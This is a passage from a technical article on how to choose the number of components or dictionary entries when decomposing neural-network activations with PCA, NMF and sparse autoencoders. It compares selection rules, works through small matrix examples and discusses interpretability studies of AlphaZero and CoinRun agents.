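The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and the second depends only on k. With k = 50, the law simplifies to about

$$L(n,50)\approx1.68\,n^{-0.181}+0.19.$$

The law predicts an error of 0.48 with 16,384 dictionary entries and 0.39 with 131,072. Halving the reducible part of the error requires a dictionary about 46 times as large. The exponent is steeper for larger k, so extra entries help more when each token can use more of them. The law holds only while k is small compared with the width of the layer, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the width.

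Like a power-law spectrum, this curve has no natural stopping size. On a plot from 1,000 to 100,000 entries, Kneedle would put the elbow at about 19,000. Extending the plot to a million would move the elbow to about 108,000. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million entries to demonstrate that their method worked at that scale. They did not choose that size from the curve. They also warn that comparing errors across sizes isn't quite fair, because a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to reach.

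Adding the constant term improved their fit substantially, which surprised them at first. One explanation they suggest is that activations contain some unstructured noise, which larger dictionaries would capture only extremely slowly. The constant can't be a true limit because, as they note, an infinitely large dictionary could have an entry for every possible activation and reconstruct everything with a single active entry per token. The 0.19 is better understood as error that falls too slowly to notice over the dictionary sizes they tested.

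### Other layers and curved features

That law describes one layer of one model. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted similar laws to all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 public SAEs from Gemma Scope. The exponent was low in the middle layers and peaked about five sixths of the way through, where it was within about 0.03 of OpenAI's 0.181.

They then compared the exponents with the shape of the activations at each layer. If activations lie near a curved surface, a combination of a few fixed directions can match the surface closely only over a small region. Curvature was the best single predictor of the exponent, and in the 9B model it accounted for 93% of its variation between layers.

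In real models, the surface's curvature and number of dimensions rise and fall together, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces where the two varied independently. For surfaces with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. The constant in OpenAI's law may therefore come from curvature as well as noise.

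At most Gemma layers, however, the collection includes only two dictionary sizes, which are enough to estimate a slope but not to show whether the curve has a kink. Only six layers had at least three usable sizes, and among these, the layers with more curvature also had higher estimated constants.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) offers two possible explanations for a smooth law. A larger dictionary may reach ever rarer features, or it may cover the same curved features with more and more entries. In the second case, the number of entries in use would be a poor estimate of the number of features. But in toy experiments where a curved feature also varied in strength, adding entries for that feature soon stopped reducing the error. The paper does not establish which explanation applies to real SAEs.

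The features SAEs learn don't divide neatly into important and unimportant ones either. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ranked them by average squared activation and by how often they activate. Over the middle of each ranking, both measures fell roughly as a power law, with exponents between 1.0 and 1.3. They fell faster at the rare end, which may reflect a real shortage of rare features or the difficulty of learning features with few examples.

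### How the data shape the curve

The spectrum of a set of activations depends on the text as well as the network. Some of the smoothness may come from language itself, in which a few words are very common and most are rare. Token embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives, under simplifying assumptions, that their spectrum inherits the power law of token frequencies. The derivation doesn't cover deeper layers, where the network has mixed each token with its context.

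The effective rank also depends on the network. Li and colleagues ran the same 15,000 web passages through copies of the models saved at different points in training. The effective rank first collapsed, then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank again.

Changing the text while keeping the network fixed can have a similarly large effect. At the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues found that the residual stream had an effective rank of 3,140 on Chinese text and 2,000 on computer code. The effective ranks of the attention and MLP outputs differed by only about 2% between the two kinds of text. On code, the residual stream's rank fell below the attention outputs' rank of 2,410.

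A narrow set of prompts could even create an elbow. Suppose an analyst writes prompts about five topics, and the layer gives each topic a distinct average activation. After PCA subtracts the overall mean, the five averages span at most four directions. If these four hold 15% of the variance each and the remaining 40% is spread evenly over 400 others, the fit curve has a sharp kink at 4. If there were 50 topics and their 49 directions shared the same 60% evenly, the kink would be at 49. The network is the same in both cases, and the elbow is one less than the number of topics the analyst chose. The elbow shows that the layer distinguishes those topics, but not how many others it could distinguish.

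Using too few prompts can also produce a drop. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, collected activations from 200 prompts and counted the covariance matrix's singular values above 0.01. They found 57 to 63 at three depths of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose layers are 4,096 numbers wide, and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, whose layers are 2,048 wide. They described the "cliff-like decay" as a stable feature of both architectures.

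The number of prompts is a simpler explanation for at least part of this. Elsewhere in the study, each prompt contributes one activation, usually from its final token. If that was also true here, the matrix had 200 rows and its rank could not exceed 200, regardless of the network. Wang and colleagues found an effective rank of about 3,600 in the middle of the residual stream, using 10 million activations from the base version of the same Llama model. The two studies define rank differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

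An analyst can test both explanations by changing the prompts while keeping the network fixed. If the drop moves when the matrix has ten times as many prompts on the same topics, it came from the number of rows. If it moves only when the analyst adds new topics, it reflects the choice of topics.

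## What other ways are there to choose the number?

When the fit curve has no clear bend, an analyst can choose K with other rules. Some keep only the components that exceed what random data would produce. Others hide part of the matrix and check how well the factors predict it. Still others repeat the decomposition to see whether the same factors return, or start with too many factors and remove those that contribute little. Most of these rules find the right number on data built to suit them, but on one set of real data, ten of them gave values from 4 to 70.

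### Comparing components with random data

In 1965 the psychologist John Horn proposed parallel analysis to correct Kaiser's rule, which keeps too many components because chance pushes some of them above the average variance. Parallel analysis measures how large the variances get by chance alone. A common version has four steps:

1. Rescale each column of the activation matrix to variance 1 and compute the spectrum.
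2. Shuffle each column separately, which keeps every neuron's values but breaks the links between neurons, and compute the spectrum again.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times and take the average, or the 95th percentile, at each position in the spectrum.
4. Working down from the largest component, stop at the first one that doesn't exceed the shuffled value at its position.

This correction is large when there are few rows. For 200 rows of independent noise with 4,096 columns, the 199 non-zero variances would be about 12 to 31 times the average, according to random matrix theory. Kaiser's rule would keep all 199 components, while parallel analysis would keep few or none. With a million rows and 3,072 columns, the variances of the shuffled data all lie within about 11% of the average, so the two rules give nearly the same result. On a power-law spectrum with exponent 1.2, parallel analysis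 would then keep about 210 components, close to the 226 that Kneedle gives on the full curve. More data reduces sampling error, but a smooth spectrum still has no natural cutoff.

Running text causes a further problem because neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so a million of them contain fewer independent examples than a million separate texts would. Shuffling destroys this similarity, so the chance correlations look smaller than they are and the rule keeps too many components. Sliding each column up or down by a different random distance would preserve most of the similarity.

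In 1986, Zwick and Velicer compared five rules on simulated data where the correct number was known, covering 96 conditions. Parallel analysis and Velicer's minimum average partial (MAP) test generally did best, while Kaiser's rule severely overestimated the number. The MAP test removes components one at a time, starting with the first, and after each removal measures the average squared correlation left between the columns. It picks the number of removed components that makes this average smallest.

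Gavish and Donoho (2014) assumed that the matrix is a low-rank signal plus independent noise of standard deviation σ in every entry. They worked out which singular values to keep so that the truncated SVD comes closest to the signal. For a large n × n matrix, these are the singular values above (4/√3)·√n·σ, or about 2.31·√n·σ.

The constant follows from a short calculation. Measure singular values in units of √n·σ, and take a piece of the signal with size x, where x is above 1. Noise inflates its measured size to x + 1/x and tilts its two singular vectors away from the true ones, so that the squared cosine of each angle is 1 − 1/x². Keeping the piece leaves a squared error of 2 + 3/x², and dropping it leaves x². It is therefore worth keeping when

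$$x^2>2+\frac{3}{x^2},\quad\text{that is, when}\quad x>\sqrt3 .$$

A piece with x = √3 has a measured size of √3 + 1/√3 = 4/√3, or about 2.31. The largest singular value of pure noise is about 2, so the rule also drops pieces with measured sizes between 2 and 2.31, which are detectable but too distorted to improve the reconstruction.

If σ is unknown, the analyst estimates it from the median singular value, and the threshold for a square matrix is 2.858 times that median. Activation matrices usually have far more rows than columns, in which case the rule keeps the components whose variance is more than about twice the median variance.

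Activations contain no such noise, so the rule treats the middle of the spectrum as noise whatever it contains. On the power-law spectrum above, it would keep about 860 of the 3,072 components, four times as many as parallel analysis. It does worse on the superposition example from the previous section, where 1,000 features in 100 neurons gave variances between about 0.5 and 1.7 times the average. All 100 components carry signal, but no variance reaches twice the median, so the rule keeps none of them. Parallel analysis would keep just under half.

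### Predicting hidden entries

Cross-validation, the standard way to choose the size of a statistical model, fits the model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. Holding out whole rows of an activation matrix does not show when K is too large for PCA, because the error on new rows never rises as K grows. PCA reconstructs a row by projecting it onto the components, which uses the same entries it is supposed to predict.

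NMF has no such guarantee, because its factors change with K, but the error on new rows often keeps falling anyway. Kim and colleagues fitted NMF to attendance at 92 library events by 39 categories of visitor, leaving out one year at a time. The error on the missing year fell by 41.9% from K = 2 to K = 3 and by another 13.3% from K = 3 to K = 4. They chose K = 3 because the factors changed less when a year was left out. The average cosine similarity between factors fitted with and without a given year was 0.9992 at K = 3 and 0.9727 at K = 4. Both values are high, so a less cautious analyst could have justified K = 4.

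Another way to choose the number of factors, K, is to hide individual entries of the activation matrix, rather than whole rows, and test how well each K predicts them. For each K, the analyst hides a random share of the entries, fits the factor matrices W and H to the visible ones, and uses WH to predict the rest. The analyst repeats this several times with different entries hidden and chooses the K with the lowest average error.

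The invented layer of six tokens shows why this error can rise again. If we hide the puppy row's entry for neuron 3, which is really 1, NMF with two factors predicts about 0.3 because puppy shares an animal factor with the cats. With three factors, the visible entries identify puppy as a dog, and the prediction is exactly 1. With four, NMF may return the four neurons as its factors and fit every visible entry perfectly. But no visible entry in the puppy row then determines its weight on neuron 3, so the prediction could be anything.

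Hiding entries is slow because each row and column then needs its own K × K matrix, whereas the usual NMF algorithms reuse one for all rows. This multiplies the work by roughly K. In *Rank Suggestion in Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, Tunnell, DeBruine and Carrier (2024) tried hiding entries in a matrix of 2,700 cells by 13,714 genes. They had planned 100 runs over the candidate values of K, but one common implementation did not finish a single run in 24 hours. A million tokens from a layer with 3,072 neurons make a matrix about 80 times larger, so an analyst would have to use a sample of the rows.

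Similar neighbouring tokens undermine this test too. The hidden entries should be predictable only through patterns that recur across the data, but an entry hidden at one token may be almost identical to a visible entry at the next. A factor that fits a single passage can then predict that passage's hidden entries, so it passes the test as if it were a general pattern, and the chosen K is too high.

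Owen and Perry's bi-cross-validation hides a block of selected rows and columns. It fits the factors outside the block, then predicts the block from the visible parts of its rows and columns. An analyst can adapt this to text by fitting the factors on some documents, using half of the neurons to find the weights for other documents, and predicting the other half. The fit then includes no neighbours of the hidden entries. This also works for PCA, because the projection no longer uses the entries being predicted.

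### Agreement between repeated runs

NMF can return different factors from different random starts, and this disagreement can help in choosing K. In the invented layer, NMF has a single best solution at K = 1, 2 and 3, but several at K = 4. The runs therefore stop agreeing as soon as K is too large, which can't be seen from the residual. Because the runs agree perfectly at all three smaller values, a rule based on agreement has to look for the largest stable K. Choosing the most stable K would favour small numbers.

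Brunet and colleagues introduced the best-known rule of this kind in 2004, for gene data. The analyst runs NMF many times at each K and assigns every row to the factor with the largest weight. A consensus matrix records the fraction of runs in which each pair of rows was assigned to the same factor. If the runs agree, the entries are all close to 0 or 1. The cophenetic correlation measures this agreement by comparing the consensus matrix with a tree of nested groups built from it, and the analyst picks the K at which the correlation starts to fall.

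Tunnell and colleagues point out that how steep a fall looks depends on how many values of K the plot includes, so this rule has the same weakness as the elbow method. They also found that the curve was erratic at values of K larger than its inventors had tried. The rule is harder to apply to activations because a token often combines several factors. If its two largest weights are nearly equal, the token can change groups between runs even when the factors barely change. The consensus matrix also has an entry for every pair of rows, so a million tokens produce a trillion entries.

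A related method, NMFk, varies the data as well as the random start. It makes many resampled copies of the matrix, decomposes each one, and looks for a K at which the factors form tight groups across the copies and still reconstruct the data well. Nebgen, Vangara and colleagues (2020) automated the choice of K in *A Neural Network for Determination of Latent Dimensionality in Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. They ran NMFk on 58,660 matrices with known numbers of features and trained a classifier to predict the number from the statistics of the runs. It was right more than 95% of the time on held-out matrices similar to those in the training set, but a classifier trained on artificial mixtures may not transfer to a layer with thousands of overlapping features.

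Changing the data tests stability more strictly than changing the starting point. Two runs on the same 500 sentences may agree because both found the same chance pattern in those sentences, and only new sentences can show this. PCA gives the same answer from every starting point, so only new data can test its stability.

Tunnell and colleagues proposed residual sensitivity to initial conditions (RSIC) after noticing that runs with almost the same total error could have very different errors at individual entries. RSIC compares the runs' errors rather than their factors. It decomposes the matrix from many random starts at each K (100 in their tests). For each entry, it computes the interquartile range of the error, which is the spread of the middle half of the runs, and then averages these ranges over the matrix. Low points on the plot of this average against K are called "islands of stability",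 and each is a candidate for the number of factors.

RSIC keeps the curve smooth by adding one factor to the random start for K to get the start for K + 1. It is designed to suggest several values, since data can have both coarse and fine structure. The method does not yet come with a theory of why the islands appear. On gene data from leukaemia patients, every K up to 5 was perfectly stable, and 5 was chosen because it was the last value before the spread rose.

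### Testing K factors against K + 1

*Rank Selection for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Cai, Gu and Kenney, 2022) chooses the number of factors with a series of statistical tests. The procedure fits NMF with K and with K + 1 factors and measures how much the extra factor raises the probability of the data. It then simulates data sets from the K-factor solution, where an extra factor can only fit noise, and refits both models to each. If the improvement is larger on the real data than on nearly all the simulated data sets, the procedure rejects K and tests K + 1. It stops at the first K it cannot reject.

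A run that gets stuck in a local minimum makes the improvement look too large or too small. This widens the spread of the simulated values, so a real factor no longer stands out. Running every simulated data set from 50 starts would fix the problem, but it took 324 hours on average for data with ten factors. Cai and colleagues instead ran each simulated data set once. They estimated the typical size of the optimisation error from 50 runs on one extra data set and removed its effect from the distribution mathematically. This cut the time to 36 hours.

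The comparison between the test and a method that hides 30% of the entries used 50 simulated data sets per setting. The table covers simulated counts of gut bacteria with Poisson noise. In the first two rows, the fourth feature is almost a mixture of the other three.

| True number of factors | Bootstrap test correct | Hidden entries correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4, with the fourth very close to a mixture | 27 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
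| 4, with the fourth slightly further away | 50 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| 8 | 50 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 10 | 47 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| 30 | 0 of 50 (average answer 25.0) | 0 of 50 (average answer 2.8) |
| No NMF structure | average answer 39.7 | 1 every time |

With normally distributed noise, both methods were almost perfect for every number of factors from 2 to 10. With 30 factors, the bootstrap test's estimate was moderately low, and the hidden-entry method missed nearly all the factors. The 30-factor result matters most for activations, since a layer probably holds many more than ten patterns.

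At the 10% significance level Cai and colleagues used, the test should have rejected the true number of factors in about five of every 50 data sets, but in most settings it never did. The correction for optimisation error may therefore make the test reject too rarely, which helps when the factors are distinct but could make it miss weak ones.

Two of the test's assumptions fit activations badly. First, it needs a model of the noise, such as Poisson counts, but a network's activations are not noisy measurements of anything. Second, it checks whether exactly K factors could have produced the data. With 100 rows, it misses small departures from a K-factor model, but with a million tokens it would detect almost any departure and reject all but very large values of K.

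### Starting with too many factors

Pruning methods start with more factors than could be needed and penalize each one, so the analyst doesn't have to test each K separately. Automatic relevance determination, which Tan and Févotte adapted to NMF in 2009, gives every factor one relevance parameter, shared by its row of H and its column of W. If a factor contributes little, the fit shrinks its parameter, which increases the penalty on that factor and shrinks it further. The number of factors that remain is the chosen K.

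Pruning takes one fit per random start instead of one for every K, which saves a lot of computation on a large matrix. The analyst still has to choose the strength of the penalty, however, and a stronger penalty leaves fewer factors. The analyst should therefore repeat the fit with twice as many starting factors and with a stronger and a weaker penalty, and report how the number of remaining factors changes.

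The number of SAE entries left after some die during training isn't an estimate of the number of features, because it also depends on how the SAE is initialized. In Wang and colleagues' SAEs for attention outputs, changing only the initial directions brought nearly all the dead entries into use.

### The same data, different answers

Tunnell and colleagues ran nine rules on eight data sets with K from 2 to 64, or from 2 to 38 where the data had only 38 rows. They treated the number of classes in each data set as the correct K. The table shows six of the data sets and leaves out the two on which no rule returned the number of classes.

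| Rule | Leukaemia | Stick figures | Faces | Four digits | Newsgroup posts | Research abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes, as they gave it | 2 | 16 | 10 | 4 | 20 | 7 or 35 |
| RSIC | 5, 10, 19, 23 | 16 | 2, 6, 9, 18 | 4, 6 | 4, 12, 24, 46 | 3, 7, 11, 20, 39 |
| Elbow, by eye | 4 | 16 | 10 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Cophenetic correlation | 3 | unclear | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Dispersion of the consensus matrix | 3 | 64 or more | 2 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
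| Agreement between two halves of the data | 2 | 13 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison with shuffled data | 5 | 18 | 50 | 17 | unclear | 64 or more |
| Hidden entries, lowest mean error | 2 | 14 | 51 | 12 | too slow | too slow |
| Hidden entries, lowest median error, corrected | 3 | 17 | 64 | 16 | too slow | too slow |
| Hidden entries, smallest spread of errors | 4 | 13 | 60 | 11 | too slow | too slow |

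Rules based on agreement consistently give fewer factors than hiding entries or comparing with shuffled data. They mostly give 2 to 5, which fits their bias toward small, stable solutions. The other two methods usually give more factors than there are classes. For the four digits, the number chosen ranges from 4 to 17 across the rules.

Some of the "errors" may be reasonable, because the number of classes need not match the best number of NMF factors. People write a 2 or a 4 in several ways, so twelve factors might describe the strokes in four kinds of digit better than four factors would. Tunnell and colleagues acknowledge this possible mismatch, but they also misdescribe the face data. They report 10 people with 40 images each, when the collection contains 40 people with 10 images each. With 40 as the target, the elbow method's answer of 10, which had looked correct, is wrong, and the closest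 answers are 50 and 51.

RSIC's lists include the number of classes for three of the eight data sets, and no rule in the comparison did better. But a list of several numbers is more likely than a single number to include the right one by chance. For the newsgroup posts, the closest of RSIC's four suggestions was 24, and the target was 20. More than half of the numbers from 2 to 64 are within four of one of these suggestions. The stick figures are better evidence because RSIC suggested only one number for them, and it was correct.

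A method's success on artificial data is little guarantee that it will work on other data. In *Assessing Methods for Evaluating the Number of Components in Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, Maisog, DeMarco and colleagues (2021) tested methods on 1,000 artificial data sets for each true number from 2 to 20, all with perpendicular patterns and 5% noise. Thomas Minka's Bayesian rule for PCA was right every time. The MAP test was wrong in at most 7% of cases, and the cophenetic correlation was right on average at every number. Bi-cross-validation's estimates rose with the true number up to about 12, then levelled off. They note that perpendicular patterns favour rules based on PCA.

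They then applied the rules to gene data from 72 leukaemia patients, for which they considered 4 factors biologically sensible. Five rules gave 4, though three of those are variants of one formula that adds a penalty per factor to the residual. The MAP test gave 20. Minka's rule, which had made no errors on the artificial data, gave 70, nearly the number of patients.

The cophenetic correlation gave 18 factors for these patients, while Tunnell and colleagues used it to get 3 for 38 patients from the same original study. The number of patients could explain some of that gap, but the two groups also read the curve differently. Tunnell and colleagues looked for the first fall in the correlation, while Maisog and colleagues took the largest K whose correlation was within 0.1% of the maximum. Data preparation also mattered. Across eight ways of centring and rescaling the matrix, the cophenetic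 answer ranged from 10 to 24 and the MAP answer from 9 to 20.

When rules disagree, some researchers combine them. Miranda and Staelens (2025), in *Whole body dynamic PET kernel reconstruction using nonnegative matrix factorization features*, found no single rule that worked well on their medical scans, so they combined four into one score: the error on hidden entries, the agreement between runs, the agreement between groupings of two parts of the data, and the noisiness of the factors. The score worked across several tracers and noise levels, but they set its weights by trial and only had to choose from one to six factors.

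Combining rules makes the most sense when they fail for different reasons. Testing on hidden entries can show that K is too small, and repeating the run can show which factors depend on chance. Averaging the 4 and the 70 from the leukaemia data would give 37, which no rule supports.

### What has been tried on networks

None of these comparisons used activations from a neural network, and none of the eight interpretability projects described earlier chose K with one of these rules. The nearest equivalent for networks is agreement between SAEs, which Sharkey and colleagues used in 2022 to estimate how many features a set of activations contains. They first tested it on synthetic data made from 512 known features.

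One way to choose the number is to train SAEs with dictionaries of different sizes and compare each dictionary with larger ones. For every entry in the smaller dictionary, you find the highest cosine similarity with any entry in the larger one, then average these values. A direction that is really in the data should appear at both sizes. If the dictionary has more entries than there are features, the extra entries have no feature to match, so they should lower the average. Chance matches are weak in a wide layer. Among 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, the best match for another random direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.19.

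This reasoning is sound on synthetic data, because each feature is a single direction that every SAE is trained to find. Leask and colleagues later found that larger dictionaries split and combine entries, which undermines the reasoning for real networks. In their example of colours and shapes, if the six properties have perpendicular directions of equal strength, the small dictionary's "blue" has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with its best match in the larger one, "blue square". The two dictionaries therefore agree only moderately, even though both describe the data correctly. Two dictionaries that both learned the nine colour-shape pairs would agree perfectly, and an analyst would count nine features instead of six.

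Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two SAEs with about 131,000 entries each, trained on the same activations from Llama 3 8B with different random starts, shared only about 30% of their features. How many features this implies depends on why the two runs differ. If only the shared features are real, there are about 39,000. But if each SAE drew its entries at random from one larger pool, a 30% overlap would imply a pool of about 437,000, roughly eleven times as many.

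Pruning has given a steadier count, though for weights rather than activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed the 24 weight matrices in the layers of a language model with 67 million parameters. They started with 38,912 rank-one components and penalised the number that each token needed. At the end of training, 9,972 components were still alive, and an average token used 205 of them.

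They also varied the number of available components from half to four times the original number. The number that were active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while sparsity and reconstruction quality stayed roughly constant. (The count of 9,972 used a different criterion.) They ran the same test on transcoders, which are related to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. The transcoders used nearly all their dictionary entries at both dictionary sizes tested.

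The difference comes from the training method, which repeatedly switches components marked as unneeded back on, both in random combinations and in combinations chosen to disrupt the output, and requires the model's output to stay the same. If the method split one component into many near-copies and marked only one as needed for each token, the others would add unwanted output when switched back on. SAE training doesn't include this test, so it doesn't penalize splitting.

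The count in this test stopped depending on how many components the analyst supplied, and an elbow on a smooth curve doesn't provide such a count. However, the test covered one small model and varied only the number of components supplied, so the strength of the penalties could still affect the count. The method also factorises weights, so its 9,972 components are pieces of the network's computation rather than directions in an activation matrix, and the figure can't serve as K for PCA or NMF on the same model.

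## When the fit is poor, is the number wrong or the method?

Every rule for choosing K assumes that the decomposition would work well with the right K. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues had reason to doubt this in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), where they applied NMF to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs 256 channels for each of the board's 64 squares. With 10,000 positions, this gave a matrix of 640,000 rows and 256 columns for every block. They fitted 36 factors to each matrix, 720 in all, and displayed each factor as a heat map over the board.

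McGrath and colleagues could interpret several factors in early blocks. One in the third block, for example, counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square. But they couldn't explain most factors in later blocks, and they listed three possible causes: the number of factors could be wrong, the activations might not line up with the squares of the board, or a factor could represent something too complex to understand without reference to earlier layers. They reported no reconstruction error and no results for any other number of factors, so they left the first possibility untested. Using 36 factors produced some interpretable ones in early blocks, but spectra change with depth, so 36 may not suit later blocks.

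The heat maps assume that an activation at one square concerns the pieces around that square. The network's design encourages this alignment but doesn't enforce it, and if it failed, the failure would have nothing to do with K. NMF ignores the order of the rows, so shuffling the squares would make the heat maps wrong but leave the factors and the residual the same.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that some alignment survives. McGrath and colleagues used 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games to measure which pieces vary together with single neurons at the e4 square. One neuron responded to the same pair of opposing central pawns in all 20 blocks. Another responded to a central bishop in the first block, later to a pawn on e4, and finally to a knight attacking e4. Both stayed relevant to e4, but two neurons aren't enough to show how common this is.

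There is also some evidence that the later blocks are hard to describe in human terms. The team had trained linear probes, simple models that predict a human chess concept, such as king safety, from one block's activations. For most concepts, accuracy rose quickly over the early blocks and then levelled off or fell. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, the 2022 journal version, concludes that the concepts they used describe only the earlier layers and that the later ones need new techniques. Probes have no K, so choosing 36 can't have caused this result. A follow-up, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looks for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. If the later blocks contain such concepts, some factors would be hard to interpret at any K.

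### Poor fit and poor readability

The complaint about AlphaZero's factors was that people couldn't interpret them, which is a different problem from a large residual. Either problem can occur without the other. The "animal" factor from the invented six-token layer was easy to interpret but left a residual. A decomposition that returns the neurons themselves fits perfectly, even if nobody understands them.

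The distinction between a large residual and unreadable factors matters because an analyst can trace the residual to its causes with some arithmetic, while explaining unreadable factors takes experiments and usually some human judgement.

### Splitting an NMF residual into three parts

Let E(K) be the smallest squared residual that any NMF with K factors could reach. The residual of an actual run is then

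$$\|A-WH\|^2=\sum_{i>K}\sigma_i^2+\Big(E(K)-\sum_{i>K}\sigma_i^2\Big)+\Big(\|A-WH\|^2-E(K)\Big).$$

The squared error of a non-negative factorisation with K factors has three parts. The first is the least error any K factors can leave, which by the Eckart–Young theorem is the sum of the squared singular values after the Kth. One SVD of the matrix gives it, provided the analyst doesn't subtract the column means first. The second is the extra error that the non-negativity constraint adds even in the best possible factorisation. The third is the further error that remains because the optimiser didn't find that best factorisation.

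On ResNet50, for example, Fel and colleagues found errors of 0.54 for PCA and 0.57 for NMF. These are so close that about 90% or more of NMF's error must have come from having so few factors. The true share is probably a little higher, because PCA fits the column means without using a factor. Switching from NMF to another method with the same K could have reduced the error only slightly.

The two brackets are harder to separate, because nobody has an efficient way to compute E(K). Bocci, Carlini and Rapallo (2010) point out in *Perturbation of matrices and non-negative rank with a view toward statistical models* that NMF is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm that always finds the best solution probably doesn't exist. But the lowest residual from many starts can't be below E(K), so non-negativity adds at most the gap between that residual and the SVD's. If a particular run ended above the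 lowest residual, the optimiser accounts for at least the difference.

### A matrix of rank three that needs four factors

The error that non-negativity adds is easy to mistake for the result of a wrong K. Suppose, for example, that a layer has one neuron for each of four properties.

| Token | Animal | Large | Small | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| elephant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| mouse | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
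| lorry | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| bicycle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The squared entries add up to 8. The rank is 3, because the elephant and bicycle rows add up to the same vector as the mouse and lorry rows. The squared singular values are 4, 2, 2 and 0, so a truncated SVD with three factors reconstructs the matrix exactly. One such set of factors is (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1, 0), which stand for the average, "animal rather than vehicle" and "large rather than small". The elephant row is half the sum of the three.

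NMF can't use "animal rather than vehicle" as a factor, so it needs four factors. A matrix's non-negative rank is the smallest number of non-negative factors that reproduce it exactly. Bocci and colleagues give this matrix, with its columns reordered, as the best-known example of a matrix whose non-negative rank exceeds its ordinary rank.

They also explain the extra factor geometrically. With "animal rather than vehicle" on one axis and "large rather than small" on the other, the four tokens form the corners of a square. Three factors that fit the tokens exactly would have to be the corners of a triangle containing all four. The triangle would also have to stay inside the square, because every point outside the square has a negative entry, and no triangle can do both.

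With K = 3, a simple NMF solution uses the elephant, mouse and bicycle rows as its factors. It rebuilds the lorry row as half the elephant row plus half the bicycle row, which gives 0.5 for every neuron and leaves a squared residual of 1 out of a total of 8. The factors (0.50, 1.10, 0, 0.10), (0, 0.10, 0.50, 1.10) and (1, 0, 1, 0) fit better, with a squared residual of about 0.59.

| K | Squared residual, SVD | Squared residual, NMF |
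|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | above 0, at most 0.59 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a run had stopped at the simple solution with a residual of 1. The limit of three factors explains none of that residual, non-negativity explains at most 0.59, and the optimiser explains at least 0.41. More runs could remove the optimiser's share, but no run with three non-negative factors can bring the residual arbitrarily close to zero. Bocci and colleagues proved that a small enough change to a matrix never lowers its non-negative rank, so there is a minimum distance between this matrix and any matrix that three non-negative factors can produce.

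Adding a fourth NMF factor removes the rest of the residual, which suggests that K was too small. But semi-NMF also removes it with only three factors, (0, 0, 1, 1), (2, 0, 1, −1) and (0, 2, −1, 1), which suggests that the method was wrong. Both descriptions are accurate. In this example most people would prefer the fourth NMF factor, because the four factors can then be "animal", "large", "small" and "vehicle".

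The gap can be much wider. With ten pairs of opposites instead of two, and a token for every combination, the rank is 11 and the non-negative rank is 20. In other families of matrices, the gap can grow without limit. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) gives the example of a table of squared distances between m numbers. Each entry is (aᵢ − aⱼ)² = aᵢ² − 2aᵢaⱼ + aⱼ², so the rank is never more than 3, but the non-negative rank grows at least in proportion to log m. An analyst who reads K off the spectrum and then fits NMF may therefore have too few factors, even if the spectrum has a clear cutoff.

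It's also risky to conclude from failed runs that K is too small. *Heuristics for Exact Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) discusses a conjecture implying that certain 16 × 16 matrices need 16 non-negative factors. Searches from many starting points found a factorization of one such matrix with only 12.

### The same K in different networks

Unreadable factors can also come from the network itself. A 2020 study of agents that play the video game CoinRun shows this fairly directly, because the researchers kept K the same and changed only how they trained the agents.

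In CoinRun, the agent jumps over obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, and software generates each level at random. The researchers trained agents of the same design on between 100 and 100,000 different levels. They used NMF to find eight features in one convolutional layer of each agent. Two people then rated each feature on whether it consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the agent's predictions made sense. There were two agents for each number of levels, so each average in the table comes from four sets of ratings.

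| Training levels | Features rated interpretable, average | Lowest and highest rating | Unseen levels completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 4–53% | 63% |
| 300 | 13% | 6–23% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 10–21% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 35% | 24–45% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 54–90% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 85% | 75–90% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 70–96% | 99% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their own training levels, so poor play doesn't explain why some had unreadable features. The researchers suggest that an agent trained on few levels can memorise them, while one trained on many has to learn to recognise coins and obstacles. They call this the diversity hypothesis and regard it as "highly unproven".

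The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses in their ratings and describe the results as primarily illustrative. The raters didn't see the number of training levels but could partly guess it, because an agent that has memorised its levels predicts its progress more smoothly. The researchers also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which could have exaggerated it. The two raters sometimes disagreed widely. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one rater called 53% of the features interpretable and the other 9%. Still, it would take a lot of bias to produce the whole difference between 20% and 84%.

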